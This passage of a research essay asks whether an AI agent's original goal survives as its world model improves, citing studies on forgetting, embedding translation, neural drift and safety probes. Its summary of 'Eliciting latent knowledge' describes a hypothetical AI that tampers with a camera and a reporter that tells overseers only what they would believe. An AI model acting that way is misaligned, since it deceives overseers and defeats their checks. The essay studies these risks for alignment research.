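where d measures how complex the possible rules are and b is the number of bits in each example. Twice as many tasks can therefore require twice as much memory, so the learner may do no better than one that keeps a separate solution for each task. The result holds even though a single rule fits all the tasks perfectly. Conflict between tasks isn't the cause.

A simplified version of the proof shows why keeping old skills can take so much memory. Imagine 1,000 boxes of numbered balls. Each of the first 1,000 tasks shows the learner a few good balls from a different box. At that point, "every ball is good" fits everything it has seen and takes almost no memory. The last task shows that many of the other balls in one box are bad. To keep labelling the earlier examples correctly, the learner must remember exactly which balls it saw in that box. It couldn't have known in advance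 which box this would be, so it has to remember the balls it saw in all 1,000.

De Blanc's corridor agent had a similar problem, because its old scores didn't record a distinction that mattered only once there was a fifth cell. To prepare for such changes, an agent may have to store details of its goal that have no use yet.

The bound describes the hardest families of rules, and real tasks usually share much more structure. The bound also falls sharply if the learner can go through the tasks repeatedly. With c passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm replaces the factor k/ε with about (k/ε)^(2/c). For 1,000 tasks and an ε of 0.01, ten passes reduce this factor from 100,000 to 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is one reason Chen and colleagues consider replay the most promising approach. An agent could revisit old surroundings, but it might not be able to ask its original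 designers new questions.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) set a stricter standard in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. After each task, the learner's weights must meet some criterion on every task so far, whatever the tasks turn out to be. The learner therefore has to find weights that belong both to the set that suited all the earlier tasks and to the set that suits the new one. For some kinds of sets, even deciding whether they overlap is NP-hard. The paper also shows that, under further conditions, the learner needs "perfect memory", which means it can reconstruct at least one example of every distinct solution that the tasks haven't yet ruled out. It needs this because the next task might rule out all the others.

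The hardness result is less relevant to practical systems than the paper's title suggests. It holds only if the sets are complicated enough. Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate it with a linear model whose errors must stay within fixed limits, but linear programming can find weights that satisfy any list of such limits in polynomial time. Deep networks produce much more complicated sets, but developers accept approximate solutions, and the experiments with replay show that these can be very good.

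### When a network stops being able to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) shows that this loss can be severe over a sequence of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same problem in two standard kinds of reinforcement learning agent. Changing the function that each artificial neuron computes reduced the problem, but the agents still couldn't make good use of their past experience. Loss of plasticity is therefore a separate fault from forgetting, and a fix for either one doesn't (by itself) fix both.

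A network with no old goal to preserve would lose plasticity too, so this loss doesn't in itself add to the computation needed for preservation. But the remedies could add to it. One remedy, Shrink and Perturb, moves every weight towards zero and adds random noise. Another resets parts of the network to random values. Both can disturb weights that hold old knowledge, so a developer who used them would probably need more replay to keep the same old skills.

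### When new facts contradict old ones

In most of these experiments, the new material differed from the old but didn't contradict it. Preserving a legacy goal is harder because some of the goal's concepts are wrong according to the agent's new model. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations in *In Praise of Stubbornness*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When the later facts were about invented people and contradicted nothing, the model retained about 93% of the original 2,000. It retained more than 98% if training changed only neurons that were little used in earlier training.

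Clemente and colleagues then trained the model on statements that contradicted the 1,000 later facts. This badly damaged its memory of the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions. Restricting the changes to little-used neurons didn't prevent the damage. They report that accuracy fell below 60% even when they changed only 10 to 100 facts. With all the weights free to change, the contradictory facts also took twice as many passes through the data to learn. Two larger models, of up to 6 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, but all three are old and small by current standards.

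The damage may come from the size of the change rather than the contradiction itself. A model that assigns a high probability to one answer has to change a lot before it gives another, and a larger change, by Shenfeld and colleagues' measure, should cause more forgetting.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found that the form of the training data makes a large difference. They taught a newer model of 4 billion parameters twenty invented facts in sequence, most of which conflicted with what it already knew. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When training only repeated each statement, the model later answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. When training used 24 varied examples of each fact, the model answered 46% correctly.

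A further experiment showed that the difference came from how the model learned the later facts. Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while changing how the model had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. The varied examples also changed the weights less, so this may be another case of smaller changes causing less forgetting. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a small set of unrelated tests fell from 81% to 62% after it learned twenty facts.

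However, a model can fail to answer a question without having lost the knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which the model got every question about an earlier fact wrong. In the median case, the statement of that fact kept 69% of the boost in likelihood that training had given it. About 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a fact the model had learned later. It seems that the model kept a trace of the old facts but that newer ones displaced them in its answers.

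In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on biographies of two groups of fictional people, then on biographies of new people whose answers overlapped only with those of the second group. The network's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though those people never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

In their simplified model, the network's representation of each fact has one part shared with all the others and one part of its own. If α is the strength of the shared part, learning new facts initially shifts every old representation by about α times the average correction needed for the new facts. Because the old representations shift together, the differences between them survive, but the network now favours the new answers for every question. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the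 shared shift interferes with them too, and further training reverses much of it. The lasting loss comes from smaller changes to the representations of individual facts, which keep building up.

Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. A test run immediately after an update can therefore make old knowledge seem harder to keep than it is. The individual changes still have to be prevented, but they happen much more slowly.

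Contradicting other knowledge doesn't make a fact more likely to be lost either. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that models retained invented facts that conflicted with common knowledge through tens of thousands of further updates, but retained ordinary invented facts less well.

Clemente and colleagues suggest that networks should keep both versions of a contradicted fact and record when each applies. They compare this to how people who learned that Pluto was no longer a planet still remembered that it used to count as one. In the example with one weight, the network can do this with an added input, c, that is 0 for questions about the old classification and 1 for questions about the new one. If the network's output is w + vc, then w = 0 and v = 1 give the right answer to both, so resolving the conflict requires one extra weight.

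Large language models already do something like this when they explain what early chemists meant by phlogiston, so the old concept needn't take up much more room than any other piece of history. Training is harder, because somebody has to provide examples that make clear which classification a question is about. Clemente and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether such examples would prevent the damage they measured.

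## Does translating old concepts get harder as models improve?

A network may have room for both an old concept and its replacement, but an agent with a legacy goal also has to apply the old concept to situations it now represents in new terms. If this translation takes little computation however much the model improves, so does preserving the goal. If the computation required grows with the gap between the old model and the new one, goals become harder to preserve as agents learn, and training or competition is more likely to remove them. Some concepts may have no faithful translation with any amount of computation, so the agent would have to repair its goal or drop it.

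Engineers meet a version of this problem whenever they replace a model whose outputs they have stored, and they have measured what translation takes.

### Searching old photos with a new model

A neural network represents an input as a list of numbers called an embedding. A photo search system computes an embedding for every photo once and stores it. To find a person, it computes the embedding of a new photo and looks for stored embeddings close to it. When engineers train a better model, they usually can't compare its embeddings with the stored ones, because the number in a given position no longer means the same thing. They can backfill the collection by running every stored photo through the new model, but some collections hold billions of photos, so this can take a lot of computation.

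Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, looked for a way to avoid backfilling. They used a collection of 1.7 million photos of celebrities, and trained an old model on half of the people in it and a new model on all of them. Each network learned by naming the person in a photo. One part of it computes the embedding, and another part, the classifier, turns the embedding into a name. To make the new model compatible, Shen and colleagues kept the old classifier, froze it, and trained the new embeddings to work with both classifiers. The training loss is

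L(c_new, φ; T_new) + λ L(c_old, φ; T)

where φ is the new embedding model, c_new is the classifier that learns alongside it, c_old is the frozen classifier and λ sets how much compatibility counts. L is the usual error in naming people. T_new is the new training set, and T can be either the old photos or all of them. The old classifier has no entry for people it never met, so in the most successful version Shen and colleagues made one by averaging the old model's embeddings of each new person.

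If the old classifier can name people from their new embeddings, those embeddings must lie roughly where the old model would have put them. The table shows how often a search for someone in a separate test collection found the right person, with the system set to return a false match in 1% of searches for people outside the collection.

| Model for the new photo | Model for the stored photos | Right person found |
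|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, without the constraint | Old | 0.0% |
| New, with the constraint | Old | 70.7% |
| New, with the constraint | New, with the constraint | 74.4% |
| New, without the constraint | New, without the constraint | 76.9% |

The constraint made the old embeddings usable but lowered the new model's own accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. In a similar test on recognising pedestrians, it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. A simpler constraint, which pulled each new embedding towards the old embedding of the same photo, found the right person only 0.5% of the time, and Shen and colleagues suspect that it restricted the new model too much. For a legacy goal, this suggests preserving the distinctions that the goal depends on and letting the rest of the old representation change.

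Compatibility sometimes failed even though the concept, a person's identity, stayed the same. When the new model could use only non-negative numbers in its embeddings, it found the right person among the old embeddings 17.7% of the time. After a large change in the form of the training loss, the new model was also worse than the old model at searching the old embeddings.

Shen and colleagues also trained a chain of three models on a quarter, half and all of the data, making each compatible only with the one before. When searching photo embeddings stored by the first model, the first model found the right person 22.6% of the time, the second 39.0% and the third 36.1%. The third model was therefore compatible with the first without having been trained against it. But although it was the best model in the chain, it was slightly less accurate with the first model's embeddings than the second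 model was. One chain of three is too short to tell whether such losses would build up over many upgrades.

### Training a separate translator

Engineers can also leave the new model alone and train something to translate its outputs. Hu, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings*, convert new embeddings into the form of an older version, so that other teams can go on using software they built for it. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) does this for search queries. It runs a sample of stored documents through both models and adjusts a translator g to minimise the average of

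‖g(new embedding) − old embedding‖²

over the sample. If both models use 768 numbers per embedding, a linear translator has about 590,000 entries. Applying it takes less than 1% of the computation that an embedding model with 110 million parameters does for each token it reads. A linear translator is much smaller than a map like de Blanc's because it handles all possible inputs with the same few numbers, instead of treating every state separately.

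Accuracy is more of a problem than computation. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) notes that Drift-Adapter reached 95% to 99% of the new model's recall, which is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. But engineers could also keep the old model, so a translator is useful only if its recall is higher than the old model's. The smaller the upgrade, the closer it must come to the new model's recall. For the two models that *When the Bill Falls* compares, a translator would have needed 94.7% of the new model's recall to be useful. A simple rotation reached 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of translator reached 64%, so all of them would have made searches worse than not upgrading.

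The system did much better when it used the old embeddings only to pick out likely documents and then ran those documents through the new model. It almost matched the new model's recall after re-encoding about a quarter of the collection. An agent might similarly use a rough translation of an old goal to find the situations where the goal matters, and work out what it means only in those. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) applies the same idea to the links that some search systems follow between neighbouring embeddings. Its method keeps the links whose relative lengths are similar under both models and repairs the rest, although it still needs a new embedding for every document.

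### Right answers that an update loses

A better model can also get something wrong that its predecessor got right, which researchers call a negative flip. An agent whose goal is to make diamond might become much better at chemistry but start mistaking some diamonds for glass.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, counted negative flips in updates of language models, after adapting both versions to the same task. They then trained a small add-on for the new version to reduce the flips. They trained it towards the ordinary new version's predictions wherever the model in training predicted the correct next token, and towards the old version's wherever it didn't. This requires running the old version during training but not afterwards. The table gives their results on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, with flips as a share of all questions.

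| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | Flips with the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% | 71.5% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The two Llama models have almost the same accuracy, but about one answer in ten changed from right to wrong, and slightly more changed from wrong to right. In this case, the add-on improved both compatibility and accuracy, preventing 40% of the right-to-wrong changes and raising accuracy to 79.5%.

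The updates that improved accuracy most lost the fewest right answers, the opposite of what we would expect if old abilities became harder to keep as the gap between models grew. This is partly because Phi 1 had few right answers to lose, but the pattern remains when we measure losses as a share of the questions the old model got right. Llama 2 lost 14% of those and Phi 1.5 lost 8%. This evidence is weak because it covers only four updates and each model family had different training data.

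Imitating a much weaker model can reduce accuracy. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems and Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%. The add-on reduced Phi 1.5's score to 27.0% and prevented almost no flips.

Later work has found similar losses elsewhere. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judged how relevant documents were to a search. Updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, and reverting lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A different prompt produced many more flips in nearly every model family, so some of the losses depend on the wording of the prompt. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that nothing it tested reliably predicts which answers will flip, which makes it harder for developers to protect only those at risk. For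 image classifiers learning new categories, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) preserves the margin by which the right answer outscores the alternatives in the old categories, but notes that the model may then learn the new categories less well.

All of these studies use a fixed answer key. If a model changed its answer because the old concept was mistaken, the change would count as a correction. Negative flips therefore measure how well models keep using concepts that still apply, which is easier than keeping a legacy goal.

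### Translating between separately trained networks

Search engineers can train a translator by running the same documents through both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that some models share enough structure to allow translation without any matching pairs. Their method starts with two sets of embeddings, from different models and different texts. It learns a map in each direction while training further networks to tell translated embeddings from real ones. The maps must also return an embedding to nearly where it started after a round trip, as in de Blanc's corridor, and preserve how similar the texts are to one another.

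Jha and colleagues then checked whether a translated embedding was closer to the true embedding of the same text than to any of 8,191 others. This was true in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. A larger gap in age didn't make translation harder. Translation between GTR (2021) and Granite (2024), the oldest and newest models in the main comparison, succeeded 99% of the time in both directions. Between GTR and E5, which came out a year apart, it succeeded 82% to 84% of the time.

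The subject of the text mattered much more. When Jha and colleagues tried the same translators on medical records, the success rate for translating GTR embeddings into E5 embeddings fell from 84% to 1%, although the average similarity between translated and true embeddings only fell from 0.83 to 0.82. Medical records presumably resemble one another so closely that a translation can be close to the true embedding and still match the wrong patient. Such a translation might preserve a goal about patients in general but would not preserve one about a particular patient. Translations into CLIP, a model trained partly on images, matched the right text at most 35% of the time.

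Finding a translator was also less reliable than using one. The success rate was 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models and 81% with 50,000. Training was unstable enough that Jha and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. An agent that has just revised its own model should find a translator more easily, because it can run both versions on the same observations.

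### Moving concepts between language models

A goal would presumably be part of an agent's internal state, so translating between the internal states of language models is a closer test. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps between small and large models from the same family. They ran the first layers of one model, translated the result, and used the later layers of the other model to predict the next token.

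Chen and colleagues fed the output of a smaller GPT-2 model's early layers into the later layers of a larger one. The combination predicted text almost exactly as well as the smaller model alone, with a loss of 3.08 compared with 3.07. When they combined two Gemma models of 2 billion and 9 billion parameters in the same way, the loss was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The Gemma models are further apart in size, but the team also joined them at a later layer, so the size gap may not be the reason for the worse result.

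A state that was mapped from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one and back lost almost nothing. This is only weak evidence that old goals can be carried over, because the larger model uses more numbers for each state. A map can copy the smaller state into those numbers and back out even if the larger model can't use it.

Chen and colleagues also transferred sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into thousands of features. Each feature is usually inactive and may respond to something recognisable, such as food. In the larger Gemma model, the transferred features left up to 42% of the variation in the state unexplained. But in a pair of smaller models, training new features from the transferred ones took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation needed to fit the map.

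Features that track the structure of a sentence mostly transferred well, while those that track its meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues found a similar split when they translated steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's state to change its behaviour. Vectors that make a model answer in a particular language worked well for some languages, usually the more common ones, and poorly for others. Since most goals are about meaning, a translator's good average score is weak evidence that it would preserve a given goal.

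*VERS* (2026) covers a much wider range of sizes. It takes a direction that reduces expressions of doubt in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and maps it into larger models of the same family. The direction had the same effect at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, once the experimenters adjusted its strength for each model. The larger models' internal states were harder to read. A tool that describes the small model's internal states in words, then rebuilds the states from those words, recovered 63% of the variation in the small model but only 33% to 39% in models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters.

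Other studies suggest the same. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), translated steering vectors scored 5.6 points lower for faithfulness than vectors computed in the model itself. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that even the representations of language and vision models match approximately up to a rotation.

An agent may need to translate its goal in more than one way, because it has to both recognise what it wants and move towards it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that these require different calculations. To steer the new model, an experimenter sends the old direction forward through a map from the old model to the new one. To detect the concept, the experimenter translates the new model's state back into the old model's terms and applies the old detector. The two calculations give the same direction when the map is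 a pure rotation, but not in general. The paper also cautions that a successful transfer shows what a direction does in the new model but doesn't show that both models represent the concept identically.

### When a translation must exist

The theorem that Wentworth and Lorell used for the temperature of a gas may explain why so many concepts translate well. They also proved the converse. When a hidden variable explains the connection between the parts of a system, it is guaranteed to be recoverable from other models only if each part alone determines the variable.

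To prove the converse, suppose your model uses a hidden variable to explain the connection between two parts of a system. Another model could explain it just as well by using either part itself as the hidden variable. Your variable can therefore be recovered from every possible model only if it can be recovered from each part alone. The colour of a bicycle meets this requirement, because almost any small patch of the bicycle in a photo shows it.

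The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records which side came up more often. Another 1,000 flips would nearly always give the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that a model representing the coin only by its bias can recover the first answer to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a blind guess between two equally likely answers. A commenter on the forum version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper argued that the variable that captures most of what the parts share sometimes can't come close to meeting both conditions at once.

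Many systems have no variable of this kind. The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about the parts in question, but a better model improves on the old one by making some different predictions. The guarantee therefore covers concepts only where the old model was already right. For example, Joseph Priestley's samples of "dephlogisticated air" were oxygen, so a modern chemist can easily translate the phrase. But phlogiston itself has no counterpart, because a burning metal takes in oxygen instead of releasing anything.

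### A translator that grows with the model

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the main argument that translation should become harder. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan and choosing plans whose results look good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. The AI's model must somehow represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. The designers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

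Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" finds the relevant facts in the AI's model and converts them into human terms. For instance, if the model records what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the room. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video and the AI's actions alone, so it is wrong whenever the tampering is good enough to fool people.

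The size of the human simulator depends on how people think, which doesn't change as the AI improves. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to the AI's model, so it may have to grow as more layers come between them, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. If it does, training that favours simple solutions will eventually select the simulator.

The same can happen with computation. Suppose that simulating a person's judgement takes a billion steps, and that the translator has to consult one in every thousand parts of the AI's model, taking one step for each part it consults. If the model has 10¹¹ parts, the translator takes 100 million steps, a tenth as many as the simulator. If the model has 10¹³ parts, a figure Christiano and colleagues use as an example, the translator takes 10 billion steps, ten times as many as the simulator.

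But if the agent does at least one step of its own for every part of its model, the translator adds no more than 0.1% to its computation in either case. Training might still remove the translator, because a penalty on computation favors whichever of the translator and the simulator uses less, regardless of how much the rest of the agent uses.

If the reporter's answers defined what the agent wanted, the agent would go from wanting the diamond to be in the room to wanting people to believe that it was. This would be value simplification, because the new goal has a shorter description in the agent's terms and leads to different choices when the agent can tamper with the camera. This possibility is a more specific reason than Bostrom's storage requirements or Taylor's description lengths to expect a better world model to push an agent towards a simpler goal.

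The translator can reuse conclusions that the AI has already reached, while the simulator has to work out what a person would think from scratch. This advantage may grow with the model. Training on questions that take people a lot of reasoning might therefore make the translator need less computation than the simulator at any model size. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but the simulator would still need less if the training questions were easy enough. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, as a translator's should. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter could also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video.

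The argument is about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues accept that the translator couldn't grow forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, and they don't think a deep disagreement about physics is very likely. They are more worried that AI reasoning will be too messy for anyone to describe briefly in human terms.

The experiments with Qwen3 are some evidence against rapid growth in the difficulty of translation. The models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters both use 4,096 numbers to represent each token, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model uses 2,048. A linear map from the smallest model to either larger one has about 8.4 million entries, which is 0.004% of the number of parameters in the largest, and a single translated direction takes only 4,096 numbers. But the experimenters fixed the form of the map in advance, so any growing difficulty would have reduced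 accuracy rather than enlarged the map. Such difficulty may be why the larger models' states were harder to read.

### Concepts that the new model has abandoned

In all of these experiments, the concept was still useful to the newer model. A better face recognition model still tells people apart, and a larger language model still has to distinguish French from Spanish and recognise an expression of doubt. Translating concepts like these usually took little computation, and little accuracy was lost for the most common and general ones. Translation was less reliable for fine distinctions and unusual cases, such as individual medical records and less common languages.

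None of the experiments used a concept that the better model had abandoned. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility in theory, writing that the most accurate model "may simply throw away all of those familiar nodes" that people use to think about diamonds and robbers. They compare it to receiving the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules through ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but if we could watch the program run, we might find ourselves in it and match its parts to familiar objects within a few years. This could work for diamonds and robbers, which would still exist in the simulation, but not for phlogiston, because nothing in the program would correspond to it.

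Researchers could test such a case on a small scale by teaching a model an outdated theory, rewarding it for pursuing something that exists only in that theory, and then training it on evidence that the theory is wrong. If the best available translator grew or became less accurate as the model gave up the old concept, that would be direct evidence that the goal was getting harder to preserve. The model's later choices would show whether it had forgotten the goal or settled on a simpler one.

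## Representational drift and the reading of old meanings

The upgrades in those experiments happened in one step, so engineers could stop and fit a translator between the old model and the new one. An agent that learns all the time changes a little every day, so anything that applies its old goal has to work with representations that keep changing. Animals seem to manage this. In several areas of the mouse brain, the neurons active during a familiar task change over days or weeks, but the mouse still performs the task just as well. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift, and they have estimated how much adjustment it takes to keep reading a drifting code correctly.

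### Recordings in mice

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (2017), Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. Wall patterns at the start indicated whether turning left or right at the end would earn a reward. Once the mice had mastered the task, the researchers spent about a month imaging neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps convert what a mouse sees into movement. The task depends on this area. When the researchers suppressed activity there in other mice, correct turns fell from about 85% to just above chance.

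On any given day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about which turn was correct, but only about 2% did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. As some neurons stopped carrying this information, others started, so the population carried about as much each day. The mice performed almost perfectly from the first few trials each day, so they weren't relearning the task.

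Neurons often gained or lost their preference for one kind of trial, but fewer than 5% switched to preferring the opposite kind. A decoder, a formula that infers the kind of trial from the neurons' activity, therefore became less accurate over time but didn't start giving reversed answers.

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found larger changes. They followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. The strength of a neuron's response to an odour explained 94% of the variation in its responses later the same day, 52% after eight days and 8% after 32. A decoder that used only the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff correctly identified 74% of odours on the first day and 33% on the last, compared with 25% for guessing.

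Making an odour important didn't slow the drift. Schoonover and colleagues paired one odour with foot shocks, and the mice kept retreating from it for the rest of the experiment. They measured drift by treating the population's response as a direction in a space with one axis per neuron, where unrelated responses are 90° apart. The response to the shock odour turned by 1.2° a day, about the same as for neutral odours. Smelling an odour every day reduced drift to 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar odours, but the benefit disappeared when the daily exposure stopped. This would be a poor way to preserve a goal, because the parts that matter only in rare emergencies would get the least practice.

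Representations in some brain areas drift much less. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) reports that responses in the olfactory bulb, which sends signals to the olfactory cortex, stayed relatively stable over six months.

### How much of the drift is real

An electrode that slips can pick up a different neuron and make it look as if the first one has changed. Schoonover and colleagues checked for this by comparing the shapes of the electrical spikes on the first and last days. The median correlation was 0.97 for the same neuron and 0.31 between different neurons. Their better evidence is that responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted at different rates in the same neurons during the same sessions, which a slipping electrode couldn't explain.

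Changes in behaviour are harder to rule out. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) points out that gradual changes in attention, arousal or running can alter neural activity. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) finds that changes in how an individual samples a scene can also look like drift, even if the brain's circuits haven't reorganised. It doesn't rule out real drift.

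Driscoll and colleagues accounted for running speed, position and other behaviour, and most neurons still changed. In the visual cortex, *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024) excluded the half of the changes most affected by behaviour, with little effect on the total. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting neurons that feed into it. So some of the drift is probably real, although the published rates may be too high. The hippocampal result also suggests that drift isn't just unavoidable wear in the neurons themselves.

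### How a reader can keep up

Suppose a downstream neuron fires when a mouse reaches a certain spot, because it adds up the activity of 100 other neurons that fire there. Each day, three of those neurons stop firing there and three others start. If the downstream neuron keeps the same connections, it will have 40% of its original input after 20 days and none after 34. If it replaces three connections every day, it will never be missing more than 3% of its input.

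In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020), Rule, Loback and colleagues used the parietal recordings to estimate how much replacement a real code would need. They fitted decoders that estimated a mouse's position, speed and heading from a weighted sum of neural activity. Within a day, the average position error was 47 cm in a 4.5 m maze, compared with about 1.5 m for guessing. A decoder fitted on one day did worse on other days, and the error grew with the time between them.

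One way to cope with drift is to use more neurons than the task needs. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough on any one day, but the best ten kept changing. When Rule and colleagues fitted a single decoder to one or two weeks of recordings, using between 101 and 146 neurons, it performed only slightly worse than decoders fitted separately to each day. With so many neurons, many different weightings work well on a given day, and some of them work tolerably on all the days. But the researchers chose the weights using all of the recordings, whereas an animal would have to choose them without knowing how its code would drift.

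The other way is to keep adjusting the weights. Changing them by 12% to 25% per session was enough to match the separate daily decoders. With a simple learning rule that adjusts each connection using only its own strength and the latest error, changes of about 10% a day did about as well as the single decoder. Pooling 1,238 neurons from different mice reduced the necessary change to below 4% a day, because each connection then mattered less.

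These figures are low partly because the drift wasn't random. Under simulated random drift at a matched speed, the same learning rule had to change the weights by 93% a day to perform as well. Real drift interfered less with the information the decoder used, but still enough to ruin any fixed decoder eventually.

This learning rule requires the mouse's true position to calculate the error. In a maze, the walls and rewards can provide that information. There may be no equivalent for a goal, because the agent can't necessarily look at the world to check whether it is still applying the goal as its designers meant.

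*Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022) simulated neurons that correct themselves without an outside signal. When some of a neuron's inputs drift away, its activity weakens, which triggers learning that strengthens whichever inputs are active when the neuron fires. Most of its old inputs still make it fire in the right place, so it connects to the new inputs that are active there too. A simulated neuron could keep its meaning even after all 100 of its inputs had changed.

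The neuron has to make these corrections while enough of the old code remains. In the example with 100 inputs, it would still have 40 to learn from after 20 days without correction, but none after 34. Even with regular corrections, the original meaning faded in the long run.

It lasted longer when the downstream neurons also had fixed connections among themselves, which stored how their activity should fit together and let them correct patterns that didn't fit. This requires part of the network not to drift, and Rule and O'Leary don't address how that part would be learned or updated. The fixed connections also can't correct every error. On a circular track, the whole code can slowly rotate without being corrected, because every place keeps the same relation to its neighbours.

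A legacy goal would be harder to protect this way, because the fixed part would store the structure of the old world model. If that structure were de Blanc's corridor with four cells, the fixed part might correct the activity for a fifth cell as if it were an error, pulling it back towards the activity for one of the original four.

### What a starving fly gives up

Animals also use energy to form memories. According to *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, starved fruit flies die 20% faster if they have previously learned to associate two stimuli. Long-term memory takes a lot of energy, while another kind takes almost none but usually fades within four days. Starving flies stop forming long-term memories in experiments that teach them to avoid something.

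Starving flies give up the more durable of the two kinds of memory. Both kinds can store the same sort of association, and nothing suggests that starving flies learn a simpler lesson, but they are more likely to forget it within days.

Hunger doesn't shorten every memory. *Octopamine integrates the status of internal energy supply* (2024) reports that longer starvation led flies to form longer-lasting, intermediate memories of food. Flies seem to spend energy on a memory when it is likely to help them find food, much as an agent following Bostrom's rule would weigh the resources a goal takes against the chance that it will matter. However, the experiments on long-term memory measured the energy needed to form a memory, so they provide little evidence about the energy needed to maintain an old one.

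### Old probes in new language models

Fine-tuning also changes how a language model encodes information internally. A linear probe decodes that information by calculating a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, for example to classify a request as harmful or harmless. Unless developers update the probe after fine-tuning, it still uses the weights that were fitted to the old encoding.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger reasoning model. The table gives the results for the distilled models. Accuracy is the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one, so guessing would give 0.5.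 Rotation is the angle between the old and new directions that separate unsafe from safe requests.

| Base model | Rotation | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled model | New probe, distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

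The old probes worked about as well as before, and still worked after the change to the chat models. They kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe requests that a new probe could achieve, more than the 82% to 86% expected if the rotation had been the only source of loss. A probe registers only movement along its own direction, so part of the rotation probably didn't affect it, much as some of the drift in mice doesn't affect a decoder.

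The probes' cutoffs between harmful and harmless requests were less reliable. On requests that sounded harmful but weren't, the probes gave false alarms 29% to 42% of the time in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Similarly, an agent might still rank possible diamonds correctly but start counting some glass as diamond.

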